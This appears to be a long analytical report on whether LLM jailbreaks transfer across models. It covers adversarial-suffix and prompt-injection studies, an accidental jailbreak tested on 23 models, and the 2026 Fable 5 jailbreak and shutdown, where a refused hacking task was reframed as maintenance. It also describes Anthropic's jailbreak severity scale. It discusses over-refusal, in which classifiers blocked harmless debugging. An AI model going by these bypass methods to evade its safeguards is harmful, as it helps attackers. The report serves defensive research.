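The best-known claim that jailbreaks transfer between models comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their software searched for short, mostly meaningless strings of text that would jailbreak small open-weight models when added to a harmful request. The researchers then tested the strings on commercial models, with 388 requests they had not used in the search.

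| What the researchers added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One string, found on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Up to four strings in turn, counting a success if any worked | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The middle row shows roughly what a buyer would get from a single prompt, and the bottom row what a buyer would get from a small pack. PaLM 2 was also at a disadvantage because the researchers generated eight answers from it each time and counted a success if any of them complied, whereas they set the GPT and Claude models to give the same answer every time.

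Zou and colleagues doubted that GPT-3.5's high rate showed how well the strings would transfer in general. Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, so a string that worked on Vicuna was more likely to work on ChatGPT's own model. They also noticed that Claude's website seemed to filter messages before they reached the model. That filter probably doesn't explain the 2.1% for Claude 2, because it didn't apply to access through the API, and the fixed settings suggest that the researchers used the API.

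Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) replied in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They tested strings of this kind on 13 open models and found that transfer was inconsistent. The two titles contradict each other less than they seem to. In the 2023 title, "universal" means that one string works on many requests, and "transferable" means that it works on many models. Meade and colleagues use "universal" to mean that a string works on many models. They did not deny that one string could work on many requests to a single model.

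Meade and colleagues attributed the uneven results to how developers had trained the models. Some developers teach a model to refuse by having it imitate examples of good answers. Others use preference optimization, which relies on ratings of the model's answers. The researchers found that models trained on preferences were extremely hard to jailbreak, even with strings found using those same models. Models that had only imitated examples, such as Vicuna, were much easier to jailbreak.

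This explains some but not all of the disagreement. The 2023 strings came from models of the easier kind, but they transferred to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained using preference ratings. Meta had also used them to train Llama 2, yet Zou and colleagues reported that a string found on its 7-billion-parameter chat model worked on 84% of new requests to that model. Vicuna's training history is a better explanation for GPT-3.5. More generally, a study that tests a close relative of the source model will find more transfer than one that tests 13 models of mixed origin.

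Prompts written by people were uneven too. The community prompts that Shen and colleagues tested helped far more on GPT-3.5 than on PaLM 2.

### Attacks that beat the strongest models

Two public competitions have since produced far larger collections of attacks. Both targeted AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser, and much of the evidence concerns prompt injection. The success rates therefore don't apply to chatbot jailbreaks. How the attacks transfer between models is still informative, because both kinds of attack have to get a model to disregard its training or instructions.

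*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest held in March and April 2025, when nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models 1.8 million times and succeeded about 62,000 times. The organisers, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, replayed selected successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten robust models tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same provider tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. One template, reused with only the harmful task changed, worked in 58% of the scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

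A later contest shows more clearly in which direction attacks transfer between models. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran 2,679 attacks that had won against 13 models on all 13 and two more. Every attack was an injection that also had to conceal itself from the user.

| Where the attack first succeeded | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
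|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% | 12–69%, including Opus 4.5 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | More than 10% on every one |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, and 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

Overall, 2.5% of the attacks (about 67) worked on Opus 4.5, compared with 53% on Qwen3. The Opus figure includes 44 attacks that had first worked on Opus itself. If at least half of those worked again, as Dziemian and colleagues report for the Claude and GPT models, then at most about 45 of the 2,635 attacks that had first worked on other models also worked on Opus (1.7%).

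Dziemian and colleagues think attacks on robust models transfer well because they exploit deeper weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler possibility is that these attacks came from easier scenarios. Participants beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, and those may have been the easiest 13. Attacks from easy scenarios would do well on other models even if there was nothing special about the attacks. Comparing attacks from different source models within the same scenario would help settle this. Participants could also see what had worked on one model and adapt it for others, which would inflate the transfer rates.

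Chatbot jailbreaks show a similar asymmetry. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that jailbreaks found on stronger open models often worked on smaller ones, but those that worked on weaker models did not necessarily work on larger ones. The study also replayed 40 jailbreaks from one open model on commercial models. Claude Opus refused 26 of them outright and Claude Sonnet 25, while the OpenAI and Google models each refused four or fewer. These counts give only an upper limit on how many jailbreaks succeeded, because a prompt that wasn't refused may still have failed.

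If jailbreaks sold by criminals behave in the same way, a prompt that beats the best-defended chatbot is worth more than its value on that chatbot alone, because it probably works on several others. But such prompts are hard to find, and an easier one to find, developed on a weak model, is unlikely to work on a strong one. If the seller's claim to cover nearly every major model was true, the seller was therefore more likely to have a collection of separate prompts than a single one that worked on all of them.

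### One prompt on 23 models

A jailbreak found by accident provides a more direct test. In August 2025 a safety researcher was building software to detect misbehaving AI agents and needed made-up records of their behaviour. In September the researcher realised that, with small changes, the prompt for generating these records could get a chatbot to answer almost any harmful request. Making it work reliably on one model took two to three hours. Within about three days, the researcher had confirmed that it worked on three of the four leading models of the time, without adapting it to any of them.

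The researcher later tested a refined version on 23 models from seven providers, using 179 requests about weapons and hacking. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers using the StrongREJECT instructions. Only a perfect score counted as a success, a much stricter rule than the one Nguyen and colleagues used. Where possible, the researcher tested each model with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers.

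| Model | Developer | Success without reasoning | Success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 100% | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | About 100% | Not tested |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | About 20% | 0% |

The prompt transferred very well between companies, but less well to their newer models. Anthropic's models ranged from never blocking it to always blocking it. Google's models improved too, although Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered 26 of the 29 hacking requests without reasoning and 19 with it.

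Several models answered some of the requests without the jailbreak, so the success rates do not measure its effect alone. Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the 179 plain requests, mostly describing the information as public knowledge, but answered none when the jailbreak was attached.

Grok's history shows why transfer is valuable to a seller. In the autumn of 2025, Grok 4 was among the models the prompt jailbroke most reliably. In later tests, Grok models resisted it much better, and Grok 4.5 gave only one partly complete harmful answer. Nobody has confirmed that xAI patched this particular prompt, but someone selling it could have responded to the change by moving customers to other companies' models.

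### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons why the same text should get past safeguards that different companies built.

| Explanation | Where transfer should be strongest |
|---|---|
| Shared training data | Between models that learned from similar text, however their developers taught them to refuse |
| Similar internal representations | Between models that process texts in similar ways, whatever made them similar |
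| Copying of outputs | Between a model and another model trained on its answers |
| Common weaknesses in refusal training | Between models whose developers taught them to refuse in similar ways, even if the rest of their training differed |

The four explanations overlap, and the finding that models from the same provider have similar weaknesses fits all of them, because such models usually share data, methods and internal structure.

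The most thorough evidence on internal representations comes from Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. A representation is the set of numbers that a model computes from a text while processing it. The researchers gave 10,000 harmless prompts to 20 open models and noted, for each prompt, the 100 others with the closest representations. They then measured how far two models' lists overlapped:

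Similarity = neighbours on both lists / neighbours on either list

If two models share 50 of their 100 neighbours for every prompt, the two lists together contain 150 different neighbours, so the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Using harmless prompts kept the models' refusals from affecting the result.

Angell and colleagues also tried 33 kinds of jailbreak on 313 harmful requests (10,329 inputs) and collected ten answers to each from every model. They measured a jailbreak's strength on the source model by its average score over the ten answers, and counted it as a success on the target model if the best of ten scored at least 0.5. The more similar two models' representations were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so similar representations can't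 be the only cause.

Like any allowance for retries, the best-of-ten rule makes success look more common. Weak judges also greatly overstate transfer, Angell and colleagues found.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers trained three models to imitate the harmless answers of three others from different developers. The largest rise in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42, equivalent to sharing 59 of every 100 neighbours instead of 44. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model then worked better on the model it had imitated, even though the imitator had never seen that model's answers to harmful requests.

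This experiment is good evidence that imitation increases transfer, and it supports what Zou and colleagues suspected about Vicuna and ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence that similar internal representations increase transfer, because imitation made both the models' representations and their answers more similar, and either change could have been the cause.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that a prompt can work on several models if they respond to text in similar ways, even if their internal workings differ. Models trained on similar data learn to respond in similar ways. For example, two models might each reduce a text to the same two numbers but store them in opposite orders. If model A's output is three times its first number plus its second, and model B's is its first number plus three times its second, both models give the same output.

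| | Model A stores | A's output | Model B stores | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 2, 1 | 7 | 1, 2 | 7 |
| Reworded text | 4, 1 | 13 | 1, 4 | 13 |
| Original text, with 2 added directly to the first stored number | 4, 1 | 13 | 3, 2 | 9 |

The rewording has the same effect on both models, so an attack made of text transfers perfectly, but the direct change to the stored numbers has a different effect on each. Gupta and colleagues proved this for a more general class of simple models and found a similar pattern in real ones. Attacks on internal numbers hardly ever transferred between language models. Among 16 models that can also process images, the success rate of transferred text attacks ranged from 0% to 100% and seemed higher between models built on the same language model.

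The two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. The neighbour lists depend only on which prompts are close together, and reordering the stored numbers doesn't change which ones are. Models A and B would therefore be identical by the measure that Angell and colleagues used, so their similarity score could reflect the shared behaviour that Gupta and colleagues consider decisive.

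For weaknesses in refusal training, the main evidence comes from Ball and colleagues, who studied four small open models. Earlier research had found that a model's internal state differs in a consistent way between harmful and harmless requests. Subtracting the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a "refusal direction", *v*. If *a* is the model's state after a harmful request and *a*′ its state after the same request with a jailbreak string attached, the string's push away from refusal is:

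Push = *a* · *v* − *a*′ · *v*

A large positive value means the string moved the model towards the state it is normally in for harmless requests. In all four models, each tested with 10,000 strings, the strings that pushed the model further in this direction were more likely to succeed on new requests. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation.

Most of this evidence concerns breadth. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between only two of the models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The push again predicted whether strings from Llama worked on Qwen, but too few strings from Qwen worked on Llama to show any relationship. If many developers' refusal training produces a similar direction, a string that pushes against it on one model might do so on others, but tests on two small models can't establish that.

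Shared origin clearly matters when one model descends from another. *One Leak Away* (2025) trained software to predict, from a base model's internal state, whether a jailbreak would work on a customised version of it. For versions of a Llama 2 chat model, the predictions were right about 75% of the time or more. A company that builds its chatbot on a public model may therefore inherit weaknesses that anybody can study by downloading the original. Always guessing the more common result could also score well, so how good 75% is depends on how many of the jailbreaks transferred.

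The researcher removed the accidental jailbreak's six components one at a time and retested the prompt each time. Without one of them, success on Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell by 98 percentage points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied 47% of the time. Other components also mattered on only some models. This suggests that a prompt combining several techniques can transfer because each model is vulnerable to at least one of them, even if the models have no weakness in common.

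Researchers could separate the explanations by training small models from scratch, varying the body of text, the method of refusal training, and whether the model also trains on another model's answers. Two options for each would give eight models and 56 source–target pairs. If prompts transferred more often between models trained on the same text, shared data would be the better explanation. If they transferred more often between models with the same refusal training, the weakness would lie in that method. Measuring representations in all eight models would show whether their similarity helped predict transfer beyond what shared training already predicted. Outsiders can't run this test on commercial models because the companies don't disclose enough about their training.

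### What separate classifiers add

Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should rely more on classifiers outside the model. They argue that if models trained on similar text end up with similar weaknesses, refusal training may never remove all of them. The study did not test any classifiers.

Classifiers should still reduce transfer. If a jailbreak would work on half of all requests to a new model, and the model's classifier misses 10% of all requests, the combined success rate is 5%, assuming the two kinds of failure are unrelated. It could be as high as 10% if the same wording defeats both, or zero if the model refuses every request the classifier misses.

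The accidental jailbreak got past some classifiers more often than others. With reasoning on, Muse Spark 1.1 returned an empty response, a likely sign of a separate filter, to all 179 jailbroken requests. With reasoning off, it did so for 114 of them (64%), compared with about 82% of the same requests without the jailbreak. The prompt therefore got some requests past the filter, but the model or another safeguard stopped the rest. Grok's filter blocked between 30% and 41% of the plain requests and none of the jailbroken ones.

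Claude Haiku 4.5 returned no empty responses and gave no harmful answers that counted as a success. Its refusal training may have been enough, but a provider can also have a classifier send refusals that an outsider could not tell apart from the model's own. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 returned empty responses to about half the requests. The difference between these models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could come from better training, better classifiers or both.

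A provider could measure the effect of its classifiers by running the same jailbreaks on one model with the classifiers on and then off. No provider appears to have published such a test for prompts that came from other companies' models.

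## The bypass that took a model offline: Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and took it offline three days later, after the US government learned of a jailbreak and restricted who could use the model. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found the jailbreak. They weren't selling it, and Amazon reported their findings to Anthropic.

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to everyone else. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from abilities Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, so even a minor jailbreak was bound to attract attention.

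### From release to return

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| Within days | A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator publicly claims to have jailbroken Fable 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells the US Treasury Secretary about the jailbreak Amazon found |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic suspends them for all users |
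| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reported on the evening of 18 June that both models were still offline and that Anthropic expected them back "in the coming days". On 27 June, Axios' *Scoop* reported that Fable 5 had been unavailable for 15 days. Some accounts wrongly date its return to 18 June.

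The order of 12 June followed hours of argument. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

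The order barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model without a government licence, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it cut everyone off. Automated tasks stopped midway, and companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones.

The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided this. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the company never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic did argue during the calls that the jailbreak was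 relatively simple and revealed no flaw in its safety systems. Officials who wanted the model offline that afternoon may have taken this as a refusal.

### Amazon's report or a public post

Hall, writing for 0DIN four days after the order, called the hacker's public post the order's "proximate cause". Anthropic says the order came after the government learned of Amazon's report.

Most of the evidence supports Anthropic's account, and Hall offers none for his. Herrera and Nolan's sources trace the order to Jassy's call with the Treasury Secretary the day before. Sacks attributed the jailbreak to a "highly credible" partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government, which fits Amazon much better than a hacker posting on X. The government also lifted the controls after Anthropic had trained a classifier against Amazon's technique.

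The public post may still have contributed. The hacker published screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives, but Anthropic told SecurityWeek that these did not show a jailbreak of its safety systems. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, both Amazon's report and another researcher's claims reportedly alarmed officials. Axios reports that at least five other companies called the administration on 11 and 12 June.

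Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release. Anthropic had also angered officials by adding about 50 organisations to the list of those approved to use Mythos. The administration suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. Amazon's report was very probably the immediate trigger, but it might have led only to a patch if the government had trusted Anthropic more.

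Amazon privately reported the jailbreak that did the most visible damage to a provider in 2026, and there is no sign that it asked for payment. At the time, sellers were advertising jailbreaks of nearly every major model.

### What the jailbreak produced

Katie Moussouris, the bounty expert who questioned the secrecy rules in Anthropic's biology programme, read Amazon's report after Anthropic sent it to her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus on open-source software with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws.

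Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, but it helped when the researchers presented the work as ordinary maintenance. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. According to Anthropic, the model identified a number of flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic tried to reproduce these results with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

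These tests are good evidence that the output in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could have produced. Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted, so their work was unlikely to reveal whether the model could find much harder ones. A better test would apply the same technique to code containing flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its announcement does not describe such a test.

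Moussouris denies that there was a bypass. In her view, Fable 5 did what defenders need it to do. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Most had not read the report, but they argued that other models already had similar abilities.

Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, took the opposite view, writing that Fable 5's restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days" (*Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier on Security, 2026). His two-sentence post doesn't discuss how much an attacker would have gained.

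Fable 5 refused a task and then did much of it when the researchers changed the wording, which fits the usual definition of a jailbreak. Whether the bypass was dangerous is harder to settle. Moussouris's objection is really to the safeguard, which she thinks should never have stopped the first request.

CNAS took neither side in its assessment of 26 June, which described the severity as contested and blamed the lack of an established process for testing such claims. It wanted US agencies to reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on models from several companies and judge the risk before choosing a response. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models covered part of this, but the company had an obvious interest in the result.

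### The government's reasons

The order gave a national security reason but few details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain which military uses the models made possible. The letter also covered foreigners from every country, although the rule it cited applies to a specific group of them.

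Officials told FOX Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. That directly contradicts Anthropic's account, and the government has published nothing that would let outsiders check the officials' claim. An official also told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models a threat because none of them surpassed Mythos.

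In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He neither confirmed nor denied Amazon's role, S&P Global (2026) reports. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both its old and its new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's technical experts thought well of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate in its order, though strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

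The news site Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a group linked to China of having already used the technique Amazon had found. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* relays this but adds that the basis for the suspicion was unclear. If true, it would be a much stronger reason for urgency than anything in the letter, but no public evidence supports it.

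The legal basis was doubtful too. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses a chatbot receives only its answers, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, this is probably not a "release" of the technology. The government could reply that a foreign company might train a copy from enough of those answers, but that concern applies to access in general and has little to do with Amazon's jailbreak.

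### The safety margin

Anthropic's explanation for what went wrong depends on how it had set Fable 5's classifiers. Anthropic divides requests about hacking into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into systems to test them, finding flaws that other models can't | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to trusted people |
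| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing known flaws | Allow |

"Dual-use" tasks are ones that both attackers and defenders do. Because a classifier cannot sort every request correctly, Anthropic also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

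As a simplified example of why this helps against jailbreaks, suppose the classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks, and a jailbreak disguises a request well enough to lower its score by 20 points. The safety margin lowers the score at which the classifier blocks a request from 70 to 40, so a request that the jailbreak has lowered from 80 to 60 is still blocked.

| Request | Score | Result without the margin | Result with the margin |
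|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware, disguised | 95 − 20 = 75 | No answer | No answer |
| Exploit for a new flaw, disguised | 80 − 20 = 60 | Answer | No answer |
| Search for an easy flaw, disguised | 50 − 20 = 30 | Answer | Answer |
| Ordinary bug fix, not disguised | 45 | Answer | No answer |

The margin stops the disguised exploit, but it also blocks someone with an innocent bug to fix. The third request is the closest to what Anthropic says Amazon found. That jailbreak got past the classifier, but only reached something the margin was blocking as a precaution. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, and classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June the same way.

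A large safety margin also makes embarrassing reports more likely. When a model refuses more harmless requests, people have more chances to get it to do something it has just refused. Each success looks like a failure of the safeguards, even when the answer is available elsewhere, so Anthropic's caution may have helped cause the incident.

### The new classifier and its cost

Although the jailbreak was minor, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give some information but not enough to help an attacker.

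The announcement doesn't describe the test behind this figure. If the remaining attempts got through at random, a patient attacker could keep retrying, but that would probably leave dozens of blocked requests on the account. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which makes repeated attempts riskier than on a service that keeps no records.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws as those in Amazon's report, so for those examples the patch may have changed which model answered more than what an attacker could learn. The patch would matter more if someone used the technique to look for flaws that only Fable 5 could find.

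Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it doesn't say by how much. Even a small increase could affect many people, because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose that customers send a million coding requests a day, of which 100 use the technique. A classifier that catches 99% of these attempts would block 99 a day. If it also wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, it would block about 1,000 harmless requests a day, or ten for every real attempt.

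Moussouris had predicted this kind of drawback. She argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that debugging is the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. Attackers, meanwhile, can use open-weight and foreign models. Her argument is strongest for small organisations with few security staff, because they would gain the most from a capable model and are the least likely to get special access.

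The evidence of how bad the problem became is only anecdotal. A columnist at the law firm Steptoe found that Fable 5 had refused bland patent questions about pharmaceutical products and seemed "even touchier" after its return. Users had also complained about the classifiers before the shutdown, so the new classifier did not cause every mistaken refusal.

The patch was only part of the agreement. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to restore the controls. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to some models and notice of significant jailbreaks. A private report about a future model could therefore reach officials sooner, through a regular channel instead of a phone call from an investor.

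### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In June Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. After the controls ended, Anthropic proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in a draft it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The scale's five levels run from CJS-0 (no severity) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

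The level depends on four scores, which Anthropic calls axes:

| Axis | What earns a high score | What earns a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Output good enough to speed up experts' attacks | Output that attackers can already get elsewhere |
| Breadth | Works on many targets or kinds of attack | Works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | Works almost at once, with little skill in using AI | Takes skilled prompting and many retries |
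| Discoverability | Anyone can find the technique | Takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted person is keeping it secret |

The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. If capability gain is zero, the grading stops there and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Graders can raise the calculated level, for instance when no patch is expected soon, but can't lower it.

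Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports Anthropic's examples from both ends of the scale. Anthropic assigns CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack, and CJS-0 to a harmless demonstration of a database attack taken from common tutorials.

Anthropic also uses Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. It was in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs used to keep records of their activity, and it let attackers take control of other people's computers. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find this flaw at two different times:

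- In December 2021, when no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have given attackers something extremely valuable. Capability gain would be high, and so would the level.
- Today every scanner detects the flaw. Capability gain is zero, so the grading stops at CJS-0.

The model does the same thing in both cases. Only the alternatives available to an attacker have changed.

The 2021 case also shows why graders need some discretion. If the jailbreak could find only Log4Shell, it would score zero for breadth, which would lower the total. The draft allows graders to raise the level when a jailbreak uncovers a new, critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

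Amazon's jailbreak had little or no capability gain by Anthropic's account, because weaker models produced the same results. With no gain, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would be CJS-0, the same level as the tutorial example. It would score near the top if, as the officials said, it opened up the full abilities of Mythos. The scale couldn't have settled this dispute, but applying it would have shown both sides that they most needed to test whether the jailbroken model could do anything that other models couldn't.

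### How publicity changes the level

Because of the discoverability axis, a jailbreak's severity depends partly on how it is distributed. A prompt that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero on this axis. If the researcher posts the same prompt on a public forum, it gets the maximum score, and the higher total may move it up a severity level.

The draft doesn't mention sales, but one of its criteria is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A prompt that anyone can buy for a few dollars through a messaging channel should therefore score almost as high as a free one, and higher than one that a seller offers privately to a single buyer for thousands of dollars. A seller who lowers the price or advertises more widely would make the jailbreak more severe, and so more urgent to patch. Providers would need to watch underground markets to keep their ratings up to date.

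Wrapper services fit the scale less well. Their customers get the jailbreak's answers but never the jailbreak itself, so a grader taking the wording literally might give a well-hidden prompt a low score for discoverability even if thousands of people were using it. Discoverability would be better judged by how many people can use the jailbreak, whether or not they can see it. The services also remove any need for skill with prompts, but the draft measures ease of weaponisation starting from the point where the attacker already has the technique.

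CNAS had proposed four axes of its own a few days earlier. Its "diffusion" axis is similar to discoverability, but distinguishes publishing a general technique from publishing a ready-to-use prompt. That distinction would suit the market in jailbreaks, since many buyers could not turn a description into a working prompt. Another axis, "depth", measures whether the jailbreak works for one answer, a whole conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for this.

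A jailbreak's level can also fall without a patch. Its capability gain shrinks as competitors release more capable models, just as it did for Log4Shell. A secret jailbreak of the most capable model might become more severe when somebody leaks it, then less severe a few months later when a free model can do the same things. A single rating from the day of the report would soon be out of date.

The discoverability axis gives companies another reason to want secrecy. A jailbreak reported confidentially gets a lower score than one made public, so a company that persuades researchers to stay silent can truthfully report less severe jailbreaks. Secrecy reduces the immediate danger but prevents outsiders from checking the other three scores.

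### Criticism of the scale

Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* offers the most detailed criticism, comparing the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Security teams have used CVSS for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Its scores describe how bad a flaw could be, but not whether anyone is exploiting it, so organisations that fixed flaws in order of score spent much of their effort on ones that attackers ignored. The US government has since stopped basing its repair deadlines on CVSS alone.

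The jailbreak scale has a similar gap, because none of its four axes measures whether criminals are already using the technique. Anthropic mentions active use when it describes its response to the most severe jailbreaks, such as one causing a devastating attack on power grids or banks. It promises to start deploying defences against these as soon as it confirms their severity. A provider can search its own records for a known technique, so it could add evidence of actual use to the scale fairly easily.

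Another complaint is that the scale ignores where the model is running. Jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than jailbreaking a model that can change a company's computer systems on its own, even if the prompt is the same. This matters to a business that builds products on Claude, but less to the trade in jailbreaks, where customers mostly want text or code they can use elsewhere.

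Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it rates. It suggests moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that already has a draft scoring system for AI security flaws. The article discloses that its writer helped to found that project. The concern is still reasonable, since Anthropic's draft scale would probably have given its lowest rating to the jailbreak that had just cost the company almost three weeks of sales.

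The scale also covers only hacking. Anthropic's hacking classifiers exclude fraud and scams that don't involve malware, although other classifiers may block some of them. Many services sold to criminals advertise help with that kind of fraud, so a jailbreak could be very useful to scammers without having a meaningful CJS level.

Anthropic invited comments on the draft in July and said it expected the scale to change. In late November 2026 it still called the scale an "early draft" on its page, and no revised version appears to have come out.
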